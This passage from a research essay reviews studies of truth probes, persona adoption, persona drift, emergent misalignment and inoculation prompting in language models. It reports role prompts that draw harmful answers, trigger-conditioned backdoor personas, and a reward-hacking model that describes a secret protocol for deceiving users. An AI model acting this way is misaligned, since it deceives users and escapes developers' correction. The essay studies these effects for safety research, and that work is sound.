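How well a truth probe works depends heavily on the layer and the statements it is trained on. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on simple sentences about cities at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, the probes almost always ranked false negated sentences above true ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Including negations in the training data also helps. The probe in *Social Priors* (2026), for example, is trained on four sets of 354 statements: facts about cities, Spanish–English translations, and the negations of both.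 Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions are reliable mainly for facts that a model can recall, and unreliable when checking a statement takes several steps, such as counting how many of five cities are in Germany.

Raw scores shift when the prompt format changes or the model gets further training, so researchers often rescale them:

calibrated score = (score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements).

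If the raw scores of false statements average −3 and those of true statements average 5, a statement with a raw score of −2.6 has a calibrated score of 0.05. This means that its raw score is a twentieth of the way from the false average to the true average, not that the model assigns the statement a 5% chance of being true.

### Playing people from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) used probes to study 15 historical personas. Ten were real people, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five were types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each persona, the researchers had another model write 120 false claims that the persona would probably have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They also collected 120 false claims on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Since both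 sets are false, a difference in how their probe scores change should come from the persona.

They trained their probe on 800 true and 800 false ordinary statements, and compared five ways of changing a model's character:

- A system prompt described the persona's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the persona's life appeared in the prompt, without the persona's name.
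- Supervised fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Character training began with a short description of the persona's voice and worldview. Preference optimization then favoured another model's in-character answers over the model's own ordinary ones, and the model finally trained on descriptions of itself as the persona.
- Fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a broadly misaligned model, with no historical persona, for comparison.

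The personas were convincing on the surface. When asked about its name, birthplace and other personal details, Llama 3.3 70B answered in character every time with the system prompt, 98% of the time after persona fine-tuning, but only half the time when given 32 biographical answers.

Sturgeon and colleagues also adapted two behavioral tests of belief from *Believe It or Not* (2025). In one, they put a false claim in the model's mouth, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded whether it defended the claim. In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were:

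| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claim defended | Later answer fits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that produced broad misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Persona fine-tuning therefore changed what the models said much more than what the probe detected. The fine-tuned models defended 65% of the true claims their personas would have accepted, so they weren't just giving in to every challenge. They often retracted false claims while staying in character.

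Character training shifted what Llama represents as true more than persona fine-tuning did. It also made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. The shifts ranked the same way in Qwen 3 8B, at +0.04 for persona fine-tuning, +0.089 for character training and +0.15 for the misaligned model.

However, the three shifts for Llama don't measure quite the same thing. The +0.124 for character training is the rise in the persona's beliefs relative to the matched falsehoods at layer 30. The rise is +0.201 at layer 56, where the researchers measured the misaligned model. Both figures come from probes retrained on each new model. The original model's probe gives only +0.04 at layer 56, but +0.39 after recalibration. Character training clearly changed something, but the size of the change depends heavily on the layer and the probe.

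For the misaligned model, the +0.28 covers denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people who committed them, while the 56% covers every kind of false claim in the test, including harmless ones. The model defended the harmless ones at high rates too, but it defended only 35% of ordinary truths. The training seems to have made it defend falsehoods in general, so the 56% is weak evidence that it had come to believe the historical claims in particular.

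Adopting a persona lowered the scores of all kinds of statements, but it lowered the persona's own false beliefs less than matched falsehoods, which complicates the conclusion that role-play is shallow. At layer 56, the difference was 0.86 points of raw score with a system prompt, 0.93 after persona fine-tuning, 0.56 after character training and 0.46 with biographical answers. It was positive for at least 14 of the 15 personas under every method. In Qwen, biographical answers produced a difference only when they described the right persona's life rather than other personas' lives.

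The persona affects what the probe detects, but not enough to make falsehoods register as true. After persona fine-tuning, the persona's false beliefs had an average calibrated score of 0.43 in Llama, compared with 0.86 for its true beliefs. The breakdown by type of statement is less reliable because it comes from layer 30, where the original probe no longer separated true statements from false ones once they appeared in Llama's chat format.

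### One record and many voices

These results suggest a third possibility, that a model may have one record of what is true, available whichever speaker it is imitating, and a separate process for working out what that speaker would say. In the shaving example, the record would mark the claim as false in the quiz, the forum and the chat, and only the forum speaker's answer would contradict it. This could also be an efficient way to predict text, since storing the facts once, plus where each group disagrees with them, should take less capacity than storing a complete worldview for every group.

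If this view is right, the mixture-of-speakers account correctly explains the forum answer, but Andreas is wrong that there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold beliefs. The capability-deficit account would still explain errors and gaps in the record, and failures to retrieve from it. The view doesn't cover matters of taste or value, where there may be no truth to record.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepted a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They trained probes on Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. On average, the best probes recovered 89% of the gap between tracking Bob's answers and tracking the truth. Probes on the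 middle layers worked best, and results from later layers were less predictable, as one would expect if a model retrieves the truth before producing the speaker's answer.

This was an easy case for the shared-record view, because the models had learned many of the facts before light fine-tuning taught them to imitate Bob. Real models learn about misinformed authors and the facts at the same time. The small models that Joshi and colleagues trained from scratch are closer to real models in that respect, and they also computed the true answer when imitating an author who would give the false one.

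The view also requires the model to represent voices in some form. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* shows how early this begins for the traits of evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. At 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, the researchers had the model write about characters with each trait and characters with its opposite, then subtracted the second group's average activations from the first's. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made it express the trait more strongly.

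Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training. They may have existed earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherently. The direction for evil reached nearly its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The directions kept changing during training. Early ones still worked after post-training, but direct preference optimization in particular reduced their effect on evil and sycophancy. Results for Apertus were broadly similar, except that directions for evil taken from most points in pre-training had almost no effect on its assistant.

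These directions represent traits, though, not speakers with opinions about hair or history. The experiment also didn't test whether steering a trait changes what a truth probe detects, so it doesn't show that the model represents voices and facts separately.

### Scores that reverse during a conversation

The main evidence against a fixed shared record comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions by giving Gemma 3 27B each possible answer and recording its activations as it processed the answer. To keep the probe from simply tracking the expected answer, they included some training prompts that declared an "opposite day", on which the model had to answer every question wrongly.

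The researchers then replayed conversations in which an AI character discussed its own consciousness or made increasingly wild claims about chakras. Scores for general factual questions, such as whether sound travels through a vacuum, stayed roughly the same. But for questions about the conversation's topic, the probe began to score false answers above true ones. When a script had two copies of the model argue about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Science-fiction stories, even one about a conscious language model, had much less effect.

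The change was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and there was little change in the 4-billion-parameter version. This fits the mixture-of-speakers account, which predicts that better models will adapt more closely to whoever is speaking.

A model may keep general knowledge in a shared record but represent the claims under discussion separately for each conversation, which could reconcile this result with the historical personas. Sturgeon and colleagues' system prompts described Darwin without discussing the aether, whereas the chakra conversation was about the claims that the probe then scored. Neither experiment tests this explanation directly.

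A reversed score can also result from how the probe was trained, as Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret value of 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish them. When Jayabahu applied such a probe to conversations with rivals, its AUROC was 0.006, as if the model represented the truth as false. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth was still recoverable, though the probe may just have read a copy of the value stated in the prompt.

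The opposite-day prompts partly protected Lampinen and colleagues against this problem, but a probe that works on those prompts may still fail when the model plays a mystic. The same reasoning makes the results for historical personas more convincing. Sturgeon and colleagues trained their probe on ordinary statements, where the truth is usually also what the Assistant would say. If the probe had learned to track what the speaker would say, it should have scored the aether as real when the model played Darwin.

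### Truth, common opinion and reliable authors

A stable probe score may not reflect a record of the truth. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) warns that probes may respond to how widely people hold a belief. The shaving myth is common, so such a probe might give it a high score in every context because of common opinion.

The historical results may partly reflect how plausible or common a claim is, rather than whether the model represents it as true. If persona fine-tuning raised the average score of the personas' false beliefs by 0.05 to 0.43, it started at about 0.38, well above the score of a typical falsehood, perhaps because old theories like the aether sound plausible and appear in many books. This is less of a concern for Mallen and colleagues' addition task, because a wrong sum of two large numbers is unlikely to be a popular belief. Their probes also tracked the truth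 in prompts where the models had learned to give a different answer, so the probes weren't just tracking the likely reply.

A truth direction might also represent a kind of author. In another experiment with invented arithmetic, Joshi and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's answer would be truthful. The probes did better when the model's training text included a group of generally truthful authors. An apparently neutral record of facts may therefore be partly a prediction of what a reliable person would write.

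Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for a single truth direction in Llama 3.3 70B. Probes trained on any one of five subjects (definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. The fictional statements included "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor", so a high probe score can mean that a claim is true within a story. But the same probes did little better than chance at recognizing answers that the model had changed to agree with a user.

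In that test, the user claimed expertise in the subject, such as a doctorate in mathematics. If the model treated the user's opinion as evidence, as Shapira and colleagues argue happens in sycophancy, it might no longer have represented its new answer as false. A probe for known falsehoods would then correctly find none. Post-training also seems to matter, because probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these answers better in the base model (AUROC 0.74) than in the post-trained model (0.62).

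When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the subjects together, including sycophantic answers, it worked well on all of them. So a general truth direction does exist, but the model may not use it to answer questions. In a smaller Llama model, steering along directions specific to one subject usually made correct answers slightly more likely relative to wrong ones, while steering along the general direction did the opposite. The effects were small, but they leave open the possibility that researchers can detect a representation of truth that is shared across the model's roles and that the model doesn't use when answering in them.

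Even a good probe's output will sometimes differ from the model's answer, and *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) finds that most such mismatches occur when the probe or the model is uncertain. A single mismatch is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the truth while playing a speaker who doesn't know it.

### Playing along or changing one's mind

Researchers also need an independent way to tell what a model believes while it plays a role, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* explains why this is hard. People can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because they know roughly what it wants. A chat model's goals are much less certain, and it acts only by producing more text. If two of its statements conflict, researchers may have no other behavior to check to learn which one was sincere.

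In the paper, researchers used a prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its own identity. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Other prompts gave models elaborate roles, such as a secret agent guarding classified documents. Gemini played the agent with stage directions about its posture and steady voice, but it almost always gave its real identity when told to stop playing such roles.

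This affects how to interpret a persona's retraction. A model playing Darwin might retract a claim about the aether because it represents the claim as false, because Darwin was modest about his theories, or because assistants tend to give way to objections, as Yao and colleagues found. The personas defend true claims much more firmly, which is evidence against explaining the retractions only by modesty or a tendency to give way. But the difference could also arise because the model is playing a character who is less committed to some beliefs than to others.

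How well a prompt or further training can change a model's belief may depend on what else the model knows. *Believe It or Not* reports that prompts could make models use a false claim without making them believe it deeply. Training on invented documents that treated the claim as true often produced lasting belief, but the belief was fragile when the claim contradicted basic knowledge of the world. A prompt may therefore change what a model represents about its own name more easily than what it represents about Paris, because little else the model knows depends on its name.

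## How other speakers return after post-training

Suppose that post-training has made the Assistant 99 times as likely as some other speaker to write the next reply. A cue that is nine times as common in the other speaker's text changes the odds to 99:9, so the Assistant still replies 92% of the time. Each further independent cue multiplies the odds again:

| Cues for the other speaker | Odds of Assistant to other | Assistant replies |
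|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99:1 | 99% |
| 1 | 99:9 | 92% |
| 2 | 99:81 | 55% |
| 3 | 99:729 | 12% |

A single odd prompt may not bring back the other speaker, even if the model can still produce it. Making the Assistant more dominant helps less than one might expect, because the number of cues needed to bring the other speaker back grows only with the logarithm of the Assistant's starting odds. If those odds are 9,999 to 1, the other speaker takes over at the fifth cue instead of the third. The cues must be independent, so making the same request three times counts for little more than making it once.

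In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) treat a model's output as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. They prove that if the bad component has any weight, and its text remains distinguishable from the good component's, then some prompt will make the model behave almost as badly as that component. The proof doesn't require the network to contain separate speakers, because any probability distribution can be split into two parts like this. It also doesn't show that ordinary users are likely to write such a prompt.

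In practice, a user can request another speaker, a long conversation can supply the cues gradually, or further training can change the odds themselves.

### Requested roles

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a role takes a model from its default character. The researchers had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) answer the same questions in 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and averaged the activations for each role. They then subtracted the average over all roles from the average for the model's normal replies to get a direction, which they called the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant and reviewer lie near the Assistant end of the axis, while bard and ghost lie far from it.

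Giving a model a role doesn't necessarily replace the Assistant. When a prompt told Qwen that it was a debugger and then asked its name, it still gave its own name and developer. After researchers pushed its activations away from the Assistant, it answered as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Under a stronger push, Llama and Gemma tended towards mystical, theatrical prose. So a model can stop speaking as the Assistant without becoming a character that the prompt describes. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) distinguishes between an identity that a model represents and one it speaks as.

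Prompts that assigned a suitable role, such as an extremist, made the three models give harmful answers 65–89% of the time, compared with 0.5–4.5% when they received the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the Assistant reduced these rates significantly. Angels and demons are about equally far from the Assistant, but a model playing a demon was more likely than one playing an angel to answer a harmful question in the next turn, so distance isn't the only thing that matters.

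The default character can also influence a role that appears to have replaced it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B harmful requests in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. The model refused all of them without a system prompt, but accepted 76% when a system prompt told it to be malicious. They then fine-tuned it to accept every harmful request. A system prompt that demanded safety reduced acceptance to 26%, whereas the original model accepted none with the same prompt. In both cases, the system prompt changed only some of the model's responses. The percentages alone can't show whether two speakers were taking turns or one speaker had mixed tendencies.

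### Drift over long conversations

Nobody has to ask for another speaker. Lu and colleagues had frontier models play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. In coding and writing help, the three target models stayed close to the Assistant. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI, they moved well away from it. The researchers also sorted the individual messages by where the next reply fell on the axis:

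| Messages that moved models away | Messages that kept them near the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Pressing the model to reflect on its own workings | Requests for a bounded task, such as a checklist |
| Demanding to know what its experience is like | Technical questions |
| Asking for writing in a particular author's voice | Editing and refinement |
| Revealing emotional distress | Practical how-to questions |

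The latest user message seems to matter most, although the word "drift" suggests a gradual build-up. Its content explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. This doesn't quite fit the odds example, in which every earlier cue keeps its full weight. A conversation can still escalate, because each user message responds to what came before.

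The same sensitivity can bring the Assistant back. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal insider information and answered several unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should research investments. After enough of these, Qwen's activations returned to the Assistant's range. When the user next asked for help with a fake passport, Qwen refused in half of the runs.

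Drift can make a model contradict itself within one conversation. Qwen at first told a user that it was not aware in the way a person is. The user kept insisting that something more was happening, and Qwen eventually called the user a pioneer of a new kind of mind and dismissed a relative's concern. This might be a new speaker, or the Assistant giving way to pressure as it does in the sycophancy experiments. To test whether the position on the axis mattered, Lu and colleagues replayed the conversation while preventing the activations from falling too far from the Assistant. They replaced the activations h at several layers with

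h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along it and τ is a floor. Above the floor nothing changes, and below it the formula adds back the shortfall. With this restriction, Qwen hedged about consciousness and didn't encourage the user's delusions. On the role-based prompts, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

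This is good evidence that leaving the Assistant's range contributes to the bad behavior. It is weaker evidence that a specific other speaker has replaced the Assistant, because the axis measures only the model's distance from it. The users were also simulated, and none of the three models was a frontier model or used reasoning.

Even coding may not keep a model in the Assistant persona indefinitely. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports drift across 23 models from ten organizations during long sessions in which AI agents write software. The drift mostly affects tone and how the models describe themselves. Replacing the session's history with a summary had almost no effect on average, but inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens largely restored the Assistant's usual manner.

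Drift also happens in the opposite direction. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes how models gradually lose a role assigned by a prompt and return to their default patterns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly from its assigned character within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause is that a model attends less to its opening instructions as the conversation grows. That would weaken the influence of any speaker established at the start and let the recent text determine which speaker the model imitates next.

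### Fine-tuning on a narrow task

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that each contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The resulting model also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. For example, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect in models trained on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct answers did not have this effect. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also produced broad misalignment, even though a reward is a number,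 with no malicious text to copy. The researchers suggest that training draws on a representation the model already has.

The researchers examined the model with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on activations from pre-training text, then found which of its 2.1 million features became more active after the harmful fine-tuning. They strengthened each of the 1,000 features with the largest increases to test whether it affected behavior. The most influential feature responds most to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice.

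Wang and colleagues' explanation, which is close to the persona selection model, is that the fine-tuning makes characters who would give bad advice more likely, and their other habits come with them. The effect was also easy to reverse. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. A change in the odds between existing speakers should be this easy to undo. However, the reversal was incomplete, because the model trained on health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one trained on secure code.

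Two other results help to explain when a behavior spreads. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used activations recorded before fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would draw misaligned answers afterward. Zhao and colleagues trained 120 models on four habits, including sycophancy and constantly mentioning goblins, with 15 system prompts. A habit tended to spread more to other contexts when the prompt put the model in a state close to its default character, and less when the state was more distant (the correlation between distance and narrowness was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). Training a model to write insecure code with no assigned role would therefore change its default speaker, and so affect almost everything it does.

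Zhao and colleagues also tested this by first training a model to answer under a "playful" prompt as it would by default, then teaching it a habit under that prompt. When the habit was sycophancy, the gap between that prompt and other contexts shrank from 26 points to 5.6.

### Persona vectors and inoculation prompting

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, like those that researchers took from early checkpoints of Olmo 3, and it is a simpler tool than a sparse autoencoder. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three uses for one. Developers can monitor whether a model is moving towards the trait, subtract the vector to suppress the trait in a finished model, or add the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. If the vector already supplies the trait during fine-tuning, the model doesn't have to learn the trait to fit the data.

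Such vectors normally come from the model's default character, the Assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that models represent the same trait, such as assertiveness, differently while playing different personas. A vector may therefore become less reliable when the model is no longer playing the Assistant.

Inoculation prompting works like preventive steering, but uses a prompt instead of a vector. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) put the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every example of insecure code during training, then removed it for testing. The models still learned to write insecure code, but the broader misalignment almost disappeared. In a simpler experiment, the researchers used training answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they told the model during training that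 it always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English, often in capitals.

Tan and colleagues think that the instruction works by making the bad answer less surprising. Suppose that a model gives a malicious answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 90% with it. The training penalty for that answer is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, without the instruction and only 0.11 with it. Training raises the answer's score, which the model later converts to a probability p, by an amount proportional to 1 − p. The instruction reduces that factor from 0.99 to 0.10. The model is already imitating a speaker who would write bad code, so training does little to make that speaker more likely in other contexts.

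The meaning of the instruction matters, since a similar-looking prompt that did not mention flawed code gave no protection. In another test, the researchers first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as a prompt that named the language. The effect was weaker in a matching test with a character called Alice, who wrote in capitals.

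### Speakers that wait for a cue

A speaker suppressed by inoculation may still be available. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of answers to a question in the same format as the biographical examples. With inoculation, a prompt during training told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, and nearly all the trained models then gave Hitler's name rarely or never. But when the researchers put that prompt back, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, produced substantial rates.

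Other remedies also worked less well under some prompts. When 90% of the fine-tuning data was insecure code and the rest was harmless chat, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Training on 10,000 harmless examples after the insecure code worked much better, though the Python format still raised the rate about tenfold, to 0.41%.

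A prompt can cue another speaker even when its wording differs from the training prompt's. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated versions of Qwen2.5 on five kinds of bad advice. The 7-billion-parameter models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the malicious system prompt used in training. Across many other prompts, the best predictor of misalignment was how closely the model's activations resembled those during inoculated training. The rank correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the prompts' texts. In a second experiment, on capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

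The mixture-of-speakers account predicts this pattern, since a cue should work through what it implies about the speaker rather than through its wording. But the result is only a correlation, and similar activations might represent something other than a speaker. Either way, consistency is hard to check, because such a model can give steady, harmless answers each time someone resamples an ordinary question, then contradict them when the prompt asks for a Python string.

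### Contradictions in fine-tuned models

These rates don't measure whether the misaligned speaker is consistent. A model that gives malicious answers 40% of the time could hold steady malicious views on some questions, or it could change its position from one run to the next. Graham and colleagues tested this with their entropy measure, using Claude Opus 4.8 to group 20 answers to each of 175 questions by the position they took. The questions covered clear-cut values, high-stakes advice, AI safety, delusions and the model itself. When the answers were shuffled and grouped again, the judge reached the same conclusion 92% of the time about whether a model had taken one position or several. A smaller judge gave similar results.

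The 16 mainstream models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06 nats of entropy (measured with natural logarithms), or about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they took the same position all 20 times on 71–94% of the questions. The questions may make these models look more consistent than they are, because post-training teaches many of the clear-cut answers.

The narrow fine-tunes, all built on GPT-4.1, had average entropies 0.10 to 0.85 nats higher. The model trained on insecure code averaged 0.89 nats, the same as if its answers were split evenly among about 2.4 positions. Asked 20 times to describe itself, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 gave one. In a smaller test with three framings, the insecure-code model and a model trained to exploit scoring rules ("reward hacks") contradicted themselves on all 20 questions.

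Betley and colleagues' post *weird generalization and inductive backdoors* reports that a model adopted a Hitler persona after training on 90 individually harmless facts from his biography, such as his fondness for Wagner. Graham and colleagues confirmed that the model often answered "Who are you?" as Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Who am I?" by telling users that they were Hitler. A version that took on the persona only after a trigger made the same mistake when the trigger was present.

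### A returning speaker, a blend or damage

The features that Wang and colleagues found in pre-training text are the best evidence that fine-tuning brings back an existing speaker. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) also favours this view. It counts garbled output separately, and finds that how often a persona appears within the training subject is often regularly related to how often it appears outside it. General damage to the model would probably produce a less regular pattern.

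However, a single returning speaker can't explain the results of Graham and colleagues. If the Assistant and one malicious character took turns, and each always gave the same answer to a question, the entropy couldn't exceed ln 2, or 0.69. The insecure-code model averaged 0.89, so there must be more than two speakers, or at least one of them must give varying answers to the same question.

The Hitler model is even harder to describe as a speaker, because someone playing Hitler would know which person in the conversation was Hitler. The fine-tuning seems to have made Hitler more likely as the speaker, and also as a topic or an answer wherever a name was called for. The usual tests of persona adoption consist only of questions about the model itself, so five questions about its name, parents, birthplace and doctor would not have revealed its confusion about which person was Hitler.

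Other answers seem to blend the original model's character with the new one. When asked about goals its developers had not intended, the insecure-code model answered in one run that it sought power, and in another that it sometimes had to break rules to do the right thing. Graham and colleagues suspect that such excuses arise when the original model's harmless tendencies combine with the new malicious ones. The reward-hacking model denied having hidden motives, then described a secret protocol for deceiving users in the same reply. Two speakers who alternated between runs would not produce a contradiction within one reply. A single dishonest character might, although liars rarely reveal a lie immediately after telling it.

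Damage is a serious alternative, because the two most incoherent models had also become worse at mathematics. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of a standard set of school problems. Graham and colleagues also trained versions of three models on answers with more written reasoning, which made them more coherent:

| Training data | Maths score | Maths score with added reasoning | Fall in entropy from added reasoning |
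|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 78% | 93% | 0.27 |
| Reward hacks | 74% | 85% | 0.33 |
| Hitler's biography | 95% | 95% | 0.16 |

The insecure-code model with added reasoning was almost as good at mathematics as GPT-4.1, but its entropy was still around 0.6, ten times the mainstream average. The Hitler model had not lost any mathematical ability. So the loss of mathematical ability can't account for all the incoherence. The lower scores may not even reflect lost ability. Training on answers without working could have taught the models to stop working problems out, which would also explain why added reasoning restored most of the scores. But school mathematics is a narrow test of damage, and a model could pass it and still mix up who "I" and "you" refer to.

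The most plausible reading is that narrow fine-tuning strengthens parts of existing characters without combining them into a coherent one. If so, these models are poor substitutes for a consistently malicious AI, though safety researchers often use them that way.

Only mixing in harmless data brought coherence back to the level of the original model. When Graham and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of politically slanted economics answers and harmless data, the models contradicted themselves no more than GPT-4.1 did. But Dubiński and colleagues tried this method, among others, and their models were still misaligned when prompts resembled the training data. Graham and colleagues did not report testing their mixed-data models with prompts that resembled the economics data, where the contradictions might have returned.

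## Experiments that separate missing ability from a change of speaker

To tell a missing ability from a change of speaker, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed. The studies closest to this design mostly keep the speaker the same and vary the decision, the pressure from the user or the size of the model. They can therefore show how much incoherence remains when the speaker stays the same, and whether there is less of it in more capable models.

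### One belief behind sixteen answers

In the most thorough of these studies, Smolin and Wilder used a single inferred degree of belief to predict a model's answers to 16 prompts. Besides patient records, the nine models considered 500 games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and 500 comparisons from social science experiments, in which the models judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average. The models had to give a probability in some form for three of the prompts and make a decision for the other 13.

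The researchers assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision j, they used

log-odds of yes = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z),

where αⱼ reflects how readily that prompt draws a yes, and βⱼ, which must be positive, reflects how sharply the answer depends on the belief. They estimated these values from one set of cases. For each new case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse.

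For capable models, the predictions ranked most of the held-out answers correctly and explained 60–90% of their variation. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

If a model's answers about a patient depended both on how likely the disease was and on which kind of speaker the record led the model to imitate, two numbers per case should predict the answers better than one. Smolin and Wilder tried adding a second number and allowing more flexible curves, but neither change detectably improved the predictions. This is some evidence against the idea that the speaker changes from case to case. However, each answer came from a separate run, so if the model adopted a new speaker in every run, the effect would look like random noise. The unexplained 10–40% of the variation leaves some room for that.

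Some prompts described the same choice in different ways. Screening a patient whenever the chance of disease is at least 10% is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins nine points if the patient has the disease and loses one point otherwise. Weaker models often had to be more confident that the patient had the disease to accept the bet than to order the test. The strongest models showed almost no such difference, as the capability-deficit account predicts.

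The prompts never changed the speaker, so a further experiment could have the model answer as a quack and then refit z to its answers. If only the α values changed, the model would be applying the same beliefs with different thresholds. If the quack ranked the patients in a different order, one number per patient would no longer be enough to fit both speakers' answers.

### Decisions that contradict a stated belief

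Small models can fail to act on a belief that they state in the same reply. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, gave six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters 200 cases from 20 public datasets. Each model reported the probability of an event and chose whether to act. To minimize the expected cost, it should act when the probability is at least

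p* = (cost of acting needlessly) / (cost of acting needlessly + cost of failing to act).

In one case, the penalty is 100 for giving a student unnecessary support and 1,000 for missing a future dropout, so support is the better choice when the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. A model that puts that chance at 30% and then withholds support contradicts itself, whatever the true chance is.

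When the models answered without reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probabilities they had stated, and the larger models were barely better. The paper calls the tested models "base models", but they are assistants that had not yet received the researchers' own fine-tuning, so the result doesn't describe models with only pre-training.

A change of speaker is unlikely to explain the inconsistency, because the models gave the probability and the decision in one short reply. Reasoning also removed most of the inconsistency in three of the four larger models, reducing their error rates to 5–8%. In the other models, 15–50% of decisions were still inconsistent. Size therefore helped only when the models could work through the costs. This may explain why Smolin and Wilder found more coherence, since all their prompts asked for reasoning first and some of their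 models were much stronger.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the models' own earlier probability estimates, each paired with the action it implied. This taught the models how to act on their estimates but did not correct the estimates. Their direct answers became more consistent, and for five of the six models the error rate on unfamiliar subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones. When the type of payoff was new, 16–43% of decisions were still inconsistent. The models seem to have learned part of a procedure they had lacked.

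The models' stated probabilities also changed when a prompt mentioned payoffs, although the evidence about the case was the same. In direct answers, they shifted by about 16–24 percentage points after allowing for sampling noise. This could be another failure of reasoning, but it is harder to interpret, because a large penalty for missing an event may suggest that somebody expects the event to happen, or that a cautious person should be answering.

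### Giving way when unsure

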